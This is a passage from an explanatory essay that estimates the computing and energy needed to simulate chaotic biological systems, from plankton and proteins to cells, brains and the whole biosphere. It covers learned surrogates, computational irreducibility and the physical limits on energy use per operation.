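The number *λ*, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast two nearly identical copies separate. A prediction stays useful until the error reaches the largest acceptable size, which happens after

horizon = ln(acceptable error / starting error) / *λ*

The logarithm makes better measurements disappointing. Each tenfold improvement in the starting measurement adds the same fixed time, 2.3/*λ*, to the horizon.

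**Plankton.** *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analyses the best long experiment on chaos in a food web. Researchers kept a container with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water and its plankton under constant light and temperature. They counted the organisms twice a week for 2,319 days, sorting them into ten groups, one of which held all the bacteria. The populations rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more, even though outside conditions stayed constant.

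The exponents were similar for every group that Benincà and colleagues could test, averaging 0.057 per day, which means that an error doubles about every 12 days. If the starting counts are 10% off and a 50% error is acceptable, the horizon is

ln(0.5 / 0.1) / 0.057 = 28 days

A statistical model fitted to the experiment's data predicted most groups well for a few days but lost accuracy after 15 to 30 days.

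Predicting what happens in the container for a year would require a starting error below half a billionth. At a typical density of a million bacteria per millilitre, that means counting the bacteria to within about 40 cells. For two years, the error would have to be far less than one bacterium.

Random noise can look like chaos, so Benincà and colleagues also calculated the exponent with a method that noise doesn't affect. It gave 0.04 per day, with a lower bound of 0.03. They had only one container, but *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* cites later evidence that chaos is widespread in plankton records from lakes and seas. Benincà and colleagues suggest that many food webs may become unpredictable after 5 to 15 generations. For trees, that could mean centuries, but nobody has a long enough record to check.

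Molecules diverge far faster. In *Chaos in protein dynamics* (1997), Braxenthaler, Unger and colleagues simulated a piece of protein in water, then repeated the run with the atoms shifted by between a ten-thousandth and a ten-billionth of a nanometre. Within one or two trillionths of a second, the two runs differed by about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. If they shifted the atoms more than a couple of trillionths of a second before the protein changed shape in the first run, it did not make that change in the second.

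*Chaos Theory and Protein Dynamics*, a conference poster, gives an exponent of 10.5 per trillionth of a second for another small protein. At that rate, each extra correct decimal digit in the starting positions extends an accurate prediction by 0.22 trillionths of a second, or about 110 time steps. Predicting one microsecond would take more than four million correct digits for every atom, while a 64-bit number holds about 16 digits.

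**Neurons.** Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, 2019) used a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex. They saved its complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that decide, for example, whether a synapse releases its transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as they do in unrelated runs. When they removed the randomness and added one spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged, though more slowly.

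Experiments on living animals show that one neuron can affect many others. London, Roth and colleagues found that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*). Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make single neurons fire in awake mice (*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*). Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less.

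### What survives the divergence

How long a model can reproduce one particular history depends on which details must match. The atoms in a simulated cell diverge from their real positions within trillionths of a second, but the simulation can keep the right number of ribosomes for an hour.

Input from outside can also bring a diverging copy back toward the original. When Nolte and colleagues sent the same sensory signals into both runs of their model, some neurons fired at the same times to within a few milliseconds, even though the model is chaotic. A simulated brain that receives the same sights and sounds as the original should therefore stay close to it for longer than 20 milliseconds, though probably not every spike will match.

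Typical behaviour is much less sensitive to small differences in the starting state. In *Uncertainty quantification in classical molecular dynamics* (2021), Wan, Sinclair and Coveney recommend running many copies of a molecular simulation from slightly different starts. The individual paths are unpredictable, but averages over them, such as how tightly a drug binds to a protein, can be reproducible. Lengthening a single run is a poor substitute for running many copies, since *Long Time Scale Ensemble Methods in Molecular Dynamics* found that separate runs still ended up in very different arrangements after 10 microseconds. Benincà told Science 2.0 that, for plankton, researchers can at best give the boundaries within which species will fluctuate.

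Responses to interventions can survive in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues stimulated each neuron 100 to 150 times. The responses varied greatly from trial to trial, but a program could usually identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. A faithful brain model should reproduce the average response to stimulating each neuron. Testing whether it does takes extra computing, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Measuring an effect one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many runs.

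Two living copies of the same system would also diverge, so divergence alone does not make a simulated copy unfaithful. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* examined repeated laboratory experiments with a predator and its prey. Many of the repeats quickly diverged even when they began with similar numbers of predators and prey. A simulated tank of plankton should therefore be allowed to differ from a real one by as much as a second real tank would.

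This reply is right about divergence that comes from chance or tiny measurement errors, but not about divergence caused by wrong rules. A model in which the predators eat too much will also drift away from the real tank, and one run may not show which kind of divergence it is. With a dozen real tanks, a researcher can measure how much they differ from one another and check whether the model's runs fall in the same range. A researcher can't do this for a particular person or the Earth's biosphere, because there is no second living copy to compare.

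## Whether learned and simplified models make faithful simulation cheap

The largest estimates so far are for a computer that works through every atom, reaction or synapse at every step. A capable AI would have little reason to work that way. It could learn patterns from a few compute-intensive simulations, skip stretches in which little happens, and leave out details nobody would examine. If that worked, a faithful copy of the biosphere might need far less than the 10^61 FLOP/s estimated for simulating all its atoms.

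Simplified models have already worked well. Coarse-graining reduces the computing for a cell's molecular motion about a thousandfold, and the reaction-level model of JCVI-syn3A needs 5 × 10^13 times less computing than following the cell's atoms would. In both cases, people first had to understand the system well enough to decide what to leave out. Machine learning might automate this step. Researchers can train a surrogate model, often a neural network, to reproduce the results of experiments or of a simulation that needs more computing.

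### Protein shapes without time steps

A protein keeps changing shape, and biologists often want to know only how much of its time it spends in each shape. To estimate this with molecular dynamics, they simulate the protein until it has switched back and forth many times, which can take milliseconds of simulated time. BioEmu, a neural network from Microsoft Research, generates shapes without simulating the motion between them. Given the protein's amino acid sequence, it starts from random positions and removes the randomness in 30 to 50 steps to produce a plausible shape. Each sample is independent of the others, so 10,000 samples give a good estimate of how common each shape is.

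Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, trained BioEmu on structures predicted by AlphaFold, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics and about 500,000 measurements of protein stability. They tested the method on 12 small proteins that an Anton supercomputer had already simulated, each time training on 11 and predicting the twelfth. Generating 10,000 protein shapes took between a minute and an hour on one GPU. The molecular dynamics simulations would have taken 2,000 to more than 100,000 GPU-hours, so the model was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

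The surrogate's energies were off by an average of 0.74 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.6 in these units, so an error of that size between two shapes would make their ratio wrong by a factor of

e^(0.74/0.6) ≈ 3.4

That could mislead a drug designer, but Lewis and colleagues point out that two standard force fields can disagree by about as much.

The speed-up leaves out the computing that produced the training data. If a typical simulation had 20,000 atoms, 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics took roughly 10^23 FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of the computing used in the largest AI training runs. That is worthwhile for proteins, because they all consist of the same few amino acids and lessons from one often apply to another. But nobody could simulate thousands of whole-cell cycles atom by atom to use as training examples. A surrogate for the whole cell would have to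 learn from simulations of small pieces, and might get wrong how those pieces behave together.

The original BioEmu handles one protein at a time, at one temperature, without membranes or drugs, and it gives no information about the order or speed of events. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that removes several of these limits. It accepts mixtures of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and can also jump forward in time. Given the current positions and a time interval, it samples one possible arrangement at the end of that interval. A jump of 5 microseconds replaces 2.5 billion steps of molecular dynamics.

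Gastegger and colleagues used such jumps to simulate a loose protein chain called PUMA folding as it attached to a partner. They ran 500 simulations of 6.5 milliseconds each, far longer than ordinary molecular dynamics can follow, and the chain reached its correct position in 78% of them. But nearly all the motion in the training data came from simulations of a microsecond or less, and Gastegger and colleagues say that predictions about slower processes are only qualitative for now. They also compared their simulations of 78 systems with molecular dynamics over 100 nanoseconds. Most matched well, and those that didn't mostly moved too fast.

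BioEmu2 also misses about half of the arrangements that molecular dynamics finds for proteins and pairs of proteins. For the arrangements it finds, energy errors of 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole make their relative frequencies wrong by a factor of about three to seven. The user has to specify the chemical bonds in advance, so the program can't simulate a reaction.

Surrogates can also require a lot of computing. BioEmu2 can handle about 16,000 amino acids on 16 GPUs, whereas the soluble proteins in a JCVI-syn3A cell contain roughly 20 million. Part of the network combines information about every group of three amino acids, so its arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of amino acids. With 1,250 times as many amino acids, that part would need about two billion times as much arithmetic. A practical version would divide the cell into neighbourhoods and then need some way to calculate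 how they affect one another.

Cruder methods can already simulate larger systems. Mathur and colleagues describe one that simulated almost 13,000 proteins for 200 microseconds by treating each protein as a rigid object and leaving out the water. The method has no built-in timescale, so its developers had to set one using diffusion rates from molecular dynamics.

### AI virtual cells

An AI virtual cell is a network trained to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. It learns from many comparisons in which researchers measure how active each gene is in thousands of cells, then switch off a gene or add a drug and measure again. Unlike the whole-cell model of JCVI-syn3A, these models don't simulate reactions, growth or division.

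The first careful tests were discouraging. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven neural networks with deliberately simple rules. One test was to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. Every network made larger errors than a rule that added up the changes each gene caused alone. In another test, on single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a rule that predicted the same average response for every gene. The average is hard to beat because many disturbances have broadly similar effects on a cell.

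Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as existing methods across ten datasets. In a 2025 public competition, over 1,200 teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline at predicting how active each gene would be, although they had become better at distinguishing the effects of different genes. The winning team combined a neural network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

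In December 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues published *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, which describes a language model trained on 564 million cells that predicts only how a response differs from the average response. Across 32 tests involving unfamiliar drugs, genes, cell types or patients, the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covered a similar range of tests. Repeated experiments don't agree perfectly, so the achievable signal is less than the whole measured response.

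Wang and colleagues also used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would increase a marker protein on thyroid cancer cells. In the laboratory, some of the suggested compounds increased the protein and made engineered immune cells better at killing the cancer, though the effects varied between cell lines. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the experiments came after the predictions.

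The best virtual cell is therefore now clearly better than a simple average, but it still misses about half of the signal it could in principle predict. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* describes using such models to discard weak drug ideas before anyone spends years testing them. The best model may be good enough for that, but it is far from good enough to replace real cells.

Progress also seems to depend heavily on new measurements. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task, with no training set and six cell lines whose responses were new to the models. The DNA sequencer maker Illumina (2026) won with the help of its own Billion Cell Atlas, and DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that all top seven teams used real experiments. A year earlier, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had similarly found that training on unperturbed cells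 helped very little, while training on the responses of a different cell line helped consistently.

### Why surrogates fail on unfamiliar cases

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well virtual cell models predict responses in unfamiliar cells. It compared results on cancer cell lines chosen at random with results on lines chosen to be unlike those in the training data. On the unfamiliar lines, the predicted list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped 21% less with the real list. The usual measure of overall agreement fell by only 3%, so a researcher using that score alone would hardly notice the decline. For unfamiliar drugs, two of the models predicted the correct direction of change for about 81% of the affected genes, but the predicted changes were less than a third of their real size.

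A single enzyme shows why. Its reaction rate follows the formula used in the whole-cell model, *k* × *E* × [*S*] / (*K* + [*S*]). If every training example has a concentration [*S*] below a tenth of *K*, a straight line fits the data to within 10%, and a surrogate could reasonably learn one. At ten times *K*, the line gives a rate 11 times too high, because a real enzyme has a maximum rate. More examples from the same low range would hardly help. A modeller who knew that each enzyme handles one molecule at a time would have included the limit.

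Mechanistic models also fail when their makers leave something out, as when the JCVI-syn3A model omits genes of unknown function. But a modeller can usually list the missing parts, while it is much harder to tell which cases a neural network has learned badly. Errors can also come from another model that the surrogate relies on. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) gives the example of pro-IL-18, an immune protein for which a wrong starting structure can lead BioEmu to a wrong set of shapes.

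A surrogate normally counts as a simulation and not an emulation, because an emulation, in the terms used here, has to follow the same rule from one state to the next as the real system does. The original BioEmu has no such rule, because it produces shapes in no particular order. Its name is short for "biomolecular emulator", but machine-learning researchers use "emulator" for any fast stand-in. A virtual cell predicts the pattern of gene activity that follows a disturbance without modelling any of the chemistry in between.

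BioEmu2 is closer to being an emulation. It would be one, with coarse time steps, if its jumps had exactly the right probabilities for every starting arrangement. So far, the jumps are known only to roughly match molecular dynamics for the systems and timescales tested.

### Computing detail only where someone looks

Another way to save computing is to leave most of the world vague until somebody examines it. Video games do this by drawing only the part of a landscape the player can see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to entire worlds in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He argued that a future civilisation simulating its ancestors would need only enough detail to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong. The simulation could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. The program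 would fill in suitable detail when someone was about to look through a microscope.

The saving would be enormous. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that simulating the environment would add fairly little. Even the higher figure is about a ten-billionth of the operations needed for one time step of an atom-level simulation of the biosphere.

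A program can fill in detail late if that detail had no earlier effect on anything the program was tracking. A 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück shows both when this works and when it doesn't. They grew separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus. Most cultures in one set had few or no resistant bacteria, but one had 107. The resistance came from mutations that happened before the virus arrived, and an early mutation left many resistant descendants.

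A program could simulate this experiment without tracking individual mutations. Until the virus arrives, resistant and ordinary bacteria grow in nearly the same way, so the program has to track only the total number of bacteria. When the virus arrives, the program can draw the number of resistant bacteria from the known probability distribution. The result meets the statistical standard of faithfulness, although it won't match the history of any particular culture.

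Suppose the mutation also makes the bacteria release a toxin that slowly kills a plant. The plant starts to wilt before anyone examines the bacteria, so the program has to account for the mutation by then. It can't identify such mutations in advance unless it follows them or has a reliable rule for their consequences. The same problem arises with a tumour that starts from one cell or a new virus that starts in one bat.

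Bostrom recognized part of this problem when he noted that computers use microscopic events to produce results that people can check, so a simulation might have to model computers down to their logic elements. He also suggested that if an error occurred, the simulator could edit the memories of anyone who had noticed it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. Editing memories would keep the simulated people unaware of the error, but it would make the simulation of their brains less faithful. Going back a few seconds works only if somebody discovers the error soon, and the effects of a missing mutation might not appear for years.

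The method also saves much less computing when the organisms themselves are the purpose of the simulation. Bostrom's simulated people never see most of the cells in their own bodies, but those cells determine when they get hungry, fall ill and die. Every animal and bacterium also responds to its surroundings, so very little of a living world stays unobserved for long. Rock, deep water and empty air are better candidates for being left vague. This would remove the 10^66 FLOP/s for the atoms of the oceans, but most of the 10^61 FLOP/s for the atoms of living things would remain.

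### Processes without a shortcut

The failures of today's surrogates are weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could do. A mathematical limit would be stronger evidence because it would apply to any AI. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has argued since the 1980s that such a limit exists. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its behavior with much less computation than running it step by step.

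His best-known example, rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of that colour otherwise. Starting from one black cell, the middle column looks random. Many other processes do have shortcuts. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without computing every day in between.

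Computer scientists have proved part of what Wolfram claims. A theorem from 1965 shows that some calculations can't be sped up much by any method. Matthew Cook later proved that a similar row of cells, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right pattern, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do so efficiently. Together, these results mean that no method can predict rule 110's later states exponentially faster than running it, if the method has to work for every starting pattern. Smaller savings are still possible, and so are large ones for particular patterns.

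Wolfram's broader claim, that most natural processes that look complicated are irreducible, is a conjecture he supports mainly with examples. Even rule 30's random-looking output doesn't prove that the rule is irreducible. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell of its middle column always takes at least about *n* steps.

If the conjecture is true of cells and ecosystems, an AI could not find the exact position of every atom an hour from now without a great deal of computing. But a simulation usually doesn't need to reproduce exact histories, since two living copies of the same system would also diverge. Averages can be easy to predict even when the details are not. For example, very nearly half of the first billion cells in rule 30's middle column are black, which anyone could have guessed without computing them.

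Lattice gases, simple models of a fluid in which particles hop along a grid and bounce off one another, are a more useful example. Cristopher Moore and Mats Nordahl showed in 1997 that predicting a lattice gas exactly is as hard as any problem in a large class, and computer scientists believe that some problems in this class gain little from extra processors. Yet on a suitable grid, the average flow of the particles follows the ordinary equations for fluids, so an engineer can use one formula to estimate how much will flow through a pipe.

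Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 rules of the same type as rule 30. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks would follow exactly. They found one for 240 rules, including some whose details look very complicated. However, some of the simpler rules discard nearly everything of interest, and they found none for the other 16, which include rule 30.

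Averages can also be hard to predict. A programmer could design a row of cells that turns entirely black if a long calculation gives one answer and entirely white if it gives another. Predicting the average colour would then be as hard as doing the calculation. In living things, too, small events sometimes have large effects, as when one mutation spreads through a population. A model with the right rates could still give the right odds of such an event, but those rates depend on what the mutation does to a protein, which may take detailed chemistry to work out.

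Irreducibility is therefore a good argument that reproducing a particular history takes a lot of computing, but a weak argument that modelling typical behaviour does too. How much computing a shortcut saves has to be worked out separately for each output and each kind of intervention. Even a very capable AI would need to check its shortcuts against some detailed simulations or living organisms.

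## How much energy a simulated organism needs, and a living one

Simulations and living organisms both use energy, so it is possible to compare them in watts. A watt is one joule per second, which gives

power in watts = FLOP/s ÷ FLOP per joule

White, who estimated the computing needed to simulate a cell atom by atom, used 5 × 10^16 FLOP per joule as an optimistic efficiency for future computers. That is about 770,000 times the efficiency of a Rubin chip in 32-bit arithmetic. Whether computers can ever reach it depends partly on a physical limit.

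### The least energy for a bit and for a FLOP

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit in 1961. Suppose that a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, as heat. Heat is entropy multiplied by temperature, so at room temperature (300 kelvin) erasing one bit releases at least

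*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The minimum energy per bit is lower in a colder computer, but on Earth even an ideal refrigerator would use up all the energy saved.

A FLOP involves many erasures. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary chips could become. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch in each operation. The total could reach 3,000 switches if the chip needs a lot of control circuitry. A transistor running at Landauer's limit would make too many random errors, so Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu allow each switch 10 to 350 times the limit. Charging the wires between transistors takes more energy. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule, uncertain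 by a factor of about five either way.

They also expect the energy for a multiplication to grow with the square of the number of bits. That would put the ceiling for 32-bit arithmetic at about 7 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 64 times lower than the ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic. White's figure is ten times the 4-bit ceiling and 700 times the 32-bit one.

White's efficiency of 5 × 10^16 FLOP per joule doesn't break Landauer's limit, though, because it gives each FLOP enough energy to erase 7,000 bits. A 32-bit multiplication needs at least 1,900 switches by the same scaling, so each switch could release nearly four times the limit if the wires used no energy. This efficiency is therefore a best case for the simulation, and probably out of reach for anything built like today's chips.

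### Chips in 2026

| Hardware | Arithmetic | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient supercomputer, measured | 64-bit | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| Rubin chip, peak | 32-bit | 6.5 × 10^10 |
| Rubin chip, peak | 16-bit | 2 × 10^12 |
| Rubin chip, peak | 8-bit | 9 × 10^12 |
| Estimated ceiling for ordinary chips | 32-bit | 7 × 10^13 |
| Estimated ceiling for ordinary chips | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| White's future efficiency | not specified | 5 × 10^16 |

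The Rubin rows assume that a chip draws 2,000 watts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a study of how much computing different energy supplies could support, gives a range of 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The supercomputer does well partly because its benchmark solves one huge set of linear equations, which suits its chips much better than most simulations do.

AI hardware is becoming roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14 joules on NVIDIA's leading chip of 2016 and 0.44 joules on its 2024 successor. If Rubin's 16-bit efficiency kept growing by 40% a year, it would reach Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling in about 15 years.

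The energy efficiency of 64-bit arithmetic has nearly stopped improving. The second most efficient supercomputer in TOP500 (2024) reached 7.09 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Two years later the same machine was still second, and Günsch reports in *Green500* that the leader was only 3% more efficient. Chip makers have focused on chips for low-precision arithmetic, which AI companies buy.

Estimates differ on how much more energy-efficient ordinary chips can become. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation as a typical estimate of the minimum. But Rubin already uses about 110 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation, and Sharma's figures imply about 40 for a 4-bit one, if multiplications by zero that the chip skips are counted as operations. The 100-femtojoule minimum therefore can't apply to all kinds of arithmetic, so Ho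 and colleagues' method, which counts switches and wires, seems more reliable.

Moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5,000. Fetching one 32-bit number takes as much energy as about 1,000 such operations. This is a particular problem for brain models, which do little arithmetic on each synapse they fetch.

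### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate puts out enough bits to recover its inputs, so there is no minimum energy it must use.

The circuit must also stop wasting the energy it puts into its wires. An ordinary chip charges a wire suddenly and loses ½*CV*², where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* the voltage. If a chip raises the voltage gradually over a time *t*, through a resistance *R*, it loses only about

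(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

and can return most of the rest to the power supply. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold. Frank, in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, argued that such circuits could recover nearly all of the energy in their signals. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts conventional chips only about ten times from their limit and the possible gain from gradual switching at over a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold gain on top of Ho and colleagues' 32-bit ceiling would give only 7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, a seventh of White's figure.

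In practice, though, a slower circuit needs more chips to do the same work per second. Ho and colleagues point out that designers would have to rework the devices substantially to keep signals in step. A reversible program also has to keep its intermediate results, and the standard way to clear them without erasing information is to run the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the work.

The philosopher of science John Norton has a more basic objection. The theory assumes that a computer can take each step with almost no driving force, but Norton argues that random thermal motion would swamp such steps at the scale of molecules. If he is right, reversible machines would still have to release some heat at every step, though possibly much less than today's chips do.

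Molecular dynamics seems well suited to reversible computing, because Newton's laws work equally well backwards. With arithmetic that never rounds away information, a program could recover each earlier state from the current one. But reversible computing saves energy only if the computer runs slowly. Even at a million steps per second, simulating one life cycle of JCVI-syn3A would take 100,000 years, and slowing the computer a hundredfold would stretch that to 10 million.

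### How efficiently cells work

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, applied a generalised form of Landauer's limit to the making of proteins. A ribosome adds one amino acid at a time, chosen from 20 kinds. If all 20 are equally common, producing a specified one takes at least

*kT* ln 20 = 1.24 × 10^-20 joules

A ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, or 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, to add one amino acid to a protein. That is about 26 times the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for the information processed in that step. Copying one letter of DNA uses 12 molecules of ATP, about 165 times the limit for that step.

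Synapses are much less efficient. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the logic gates in modern chips at 10^3 to 10^6 times the limit per switch. So a ribosome is far closer to the limit than a transistor is, but a synapse is not. A synaptic signal and a transistor switch are not equivalent operations, though.

The figure of 26 covers only the assembly of the chain. Kempes and colleagues found that the smallest bacteria spend over ten times more energy per useful amino acid than the largest, because most of the protein they make replaces damaged protein. But the calculated limit leaves out some unavoidable work, such as gathering amino acids from the surrounding fluid, so the ribosome is somewhat more efficient than the figure suggests.

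A cell's total power is easier to compare with a computer's. JCVI-syn3A uses about 35,000 ATP per second, each worth about 8 × 10^-20 joules:

35,000 × 8 × 10^-20 ≈ 3 × 10^-15 watts

Over a 105-minute life cycle, the bacterium uses 2 × 10^-11 joules. The reaction-level simulation of the same cycle took 300 GPU-hours. At about 400 watts per A100, it used about 120 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a typical American home uses in four days. The simulation needed about 2 × 10^19 times as much energy as the bacterium.

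### Every level in watts

The table converts the operation counts for each level of detail into the power needed to run the simulation in real time. No computer could run the atom-level models that fast, so their watts are best read as joules per simulated second. The Rubin column uses the chip's peak 32-bit efficiency, and neither column includes cooling or the energy used to fetch data.

| What the model follows | FLOP/s | Watts on Rubin chips | Watts at White's efficiency | Watts in life |
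|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3A, reactions | 3 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^4 | 0.06 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| JCVI-syn3A, atoms | 1.5 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| Human cell, reactions | 6 × 10^19 | 9 × 10^8 | 1,200 | 2.5 × 10^-12 |
| Human cell, atoms | 2.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^-12 |
| Human brain, doing its tasks by any method | 10^15 | 15,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Human brain, synapses updated only after spikes | 3.2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^6 | 6 | 20 |
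| Human brain, synapses updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^8 | 280 | 20 |
| Human brain, molecules in every synapse | 1.5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^13 | 20 |
| Human body, one simple agent per cell | 10^16 | 150,000 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Human body, reactions | 2 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^16 | 100 |
| Human body, atoms | 10^47 | 1.5 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^30 | 100 |
| Earth, cohorts of animals | 1.3 × 10^9 | 0.02 | 3 × 10^-8 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
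| Earth, every animal as a simple agent | 2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^6 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Earth, a fly-like brain for every insect | 4.5 × 10^31 | 7 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Earth, reactions in every cell | 3 × 10^45 to 2 × 10^47 | 5 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^36 | 6 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^30 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Earth, every atom in every organism | 5 × 10^60 to 10^61 | 10^50 | 10^44 to 2 × 10^44 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |

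The figure for a living human cell comes from dividing a resting person's 100 watts among 4 × 10^13 cells. The last column gives the power of the whole biosphere in every Earth row. The upper end of that range comes from Hoehler's average rate of energy use. It may be too high, because plants turn about 10^17 grams of carbon a year into new growth, which stores energy at only about 10^14 watts.

At White's efficiency, following the atoms of one human cell in real time would take 5 × 10^16 watts. That is nearly a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 2,500 times the world's total power use, which Sharma puts at 2 × 10^13 watts. Simulating the cell for a day would take 4 × 10^21 joules, or about seven years of the world's energy use. On Rubin chips, the same day would take more than five million years of the world's energy use. Comparisons with world power therefore mean little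 unless they state which efficiency they assume, and the two are easy to mix up.

Simulating the reactions in every cell on Earth would require at least 160 times the Sun's power output. Simulating the cells atom by atom would require the output of millions of galaxies, based on Sharma's figure of 4 × 10^37 watts for one galaxy.

The brain is the exception. The estimate of 0.02 watts is a thousandth of the 20 watts a living brain uses, but it assumes Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which is not an estimate for an emulation. An event-driven emulation would take about 6 watts, which is also less than a living brain uses, but only if the hardware reaches White's efficiency. At Ho and colleagues' 32-bit efficiency ceiling, the same emulation would take about 4,400 watts. With current hardware, holding the model would take 34,000 H100 chips, which at 700 watts each would draw 24 million watts, over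 a million times as much as a brain.

### Why atoms are so expensive to copy

A cell spends energy on making proteins, pumping ions and moving things around. It spends nothing on working out where its atoms go next, because they simply move. A computer has to calculate every one of those movements. At White's efficiency, following a single atom in real time takes

5 × 10^14 steps per second × 5 × 10^4 FLOP ÷ 5 × 10^16 FLOP per joule = 500 watts

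A living human cell uses about 2.5 × 10^-26 watts per atom.

Better chips can't close this gap as long as they erase information. A computer that erased only one bit per atom at each step, at Landauer's limit, would still use about a millionth of a watt per atom, more than 10^19 times what the cell uses per atom. A simulation can use less energy than the living thing only if it leaves out nearly all the detail or takes far fewer steps.

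Dividing the problem the other way shows how much detail a living thing's own power would buy. These figures again use White's efficiency:

| Living thing | Its power, watts | FLOP/s that power would buy | What that is enough to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3A | 3 × 10^-15 | 150 | far less than its reactions |
| Human cell | 2.5 × 10^-12 | 10^5 | one simple agent |
| Human brain | 20 | 10^18 | spiking neurons and synapses, if event-driven |
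| Human body | 100 | 5 × 10^18 | one simple agent per cell |
| Biosphere | 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^30 to 1.5 × 10^32 | every animal as a simple agent, and perhaps a fly-like brain for every insect |

A simulated bacterium needs more energy than a living one because most of what the simulation must copy is chemistry. Simulating a brain can take less power than the brain itself uses, since the brain spends a great deal of energy on each signal. If all 20 of its watts went to its synapses, and its neurons fired once per second, each synaptic signal would use about 10^-13 joules, or 40 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. A program can represent that signal with about 100 operations, provided that the chemistry behind it doesn't matter. If a faithful copy has to follow the molecules in each synapse, the power needed for the simulation rises from 6 watts to 3 × 10^13 watts, more than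 the whole world uses now.

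## The argument that an AI would keep life in computers

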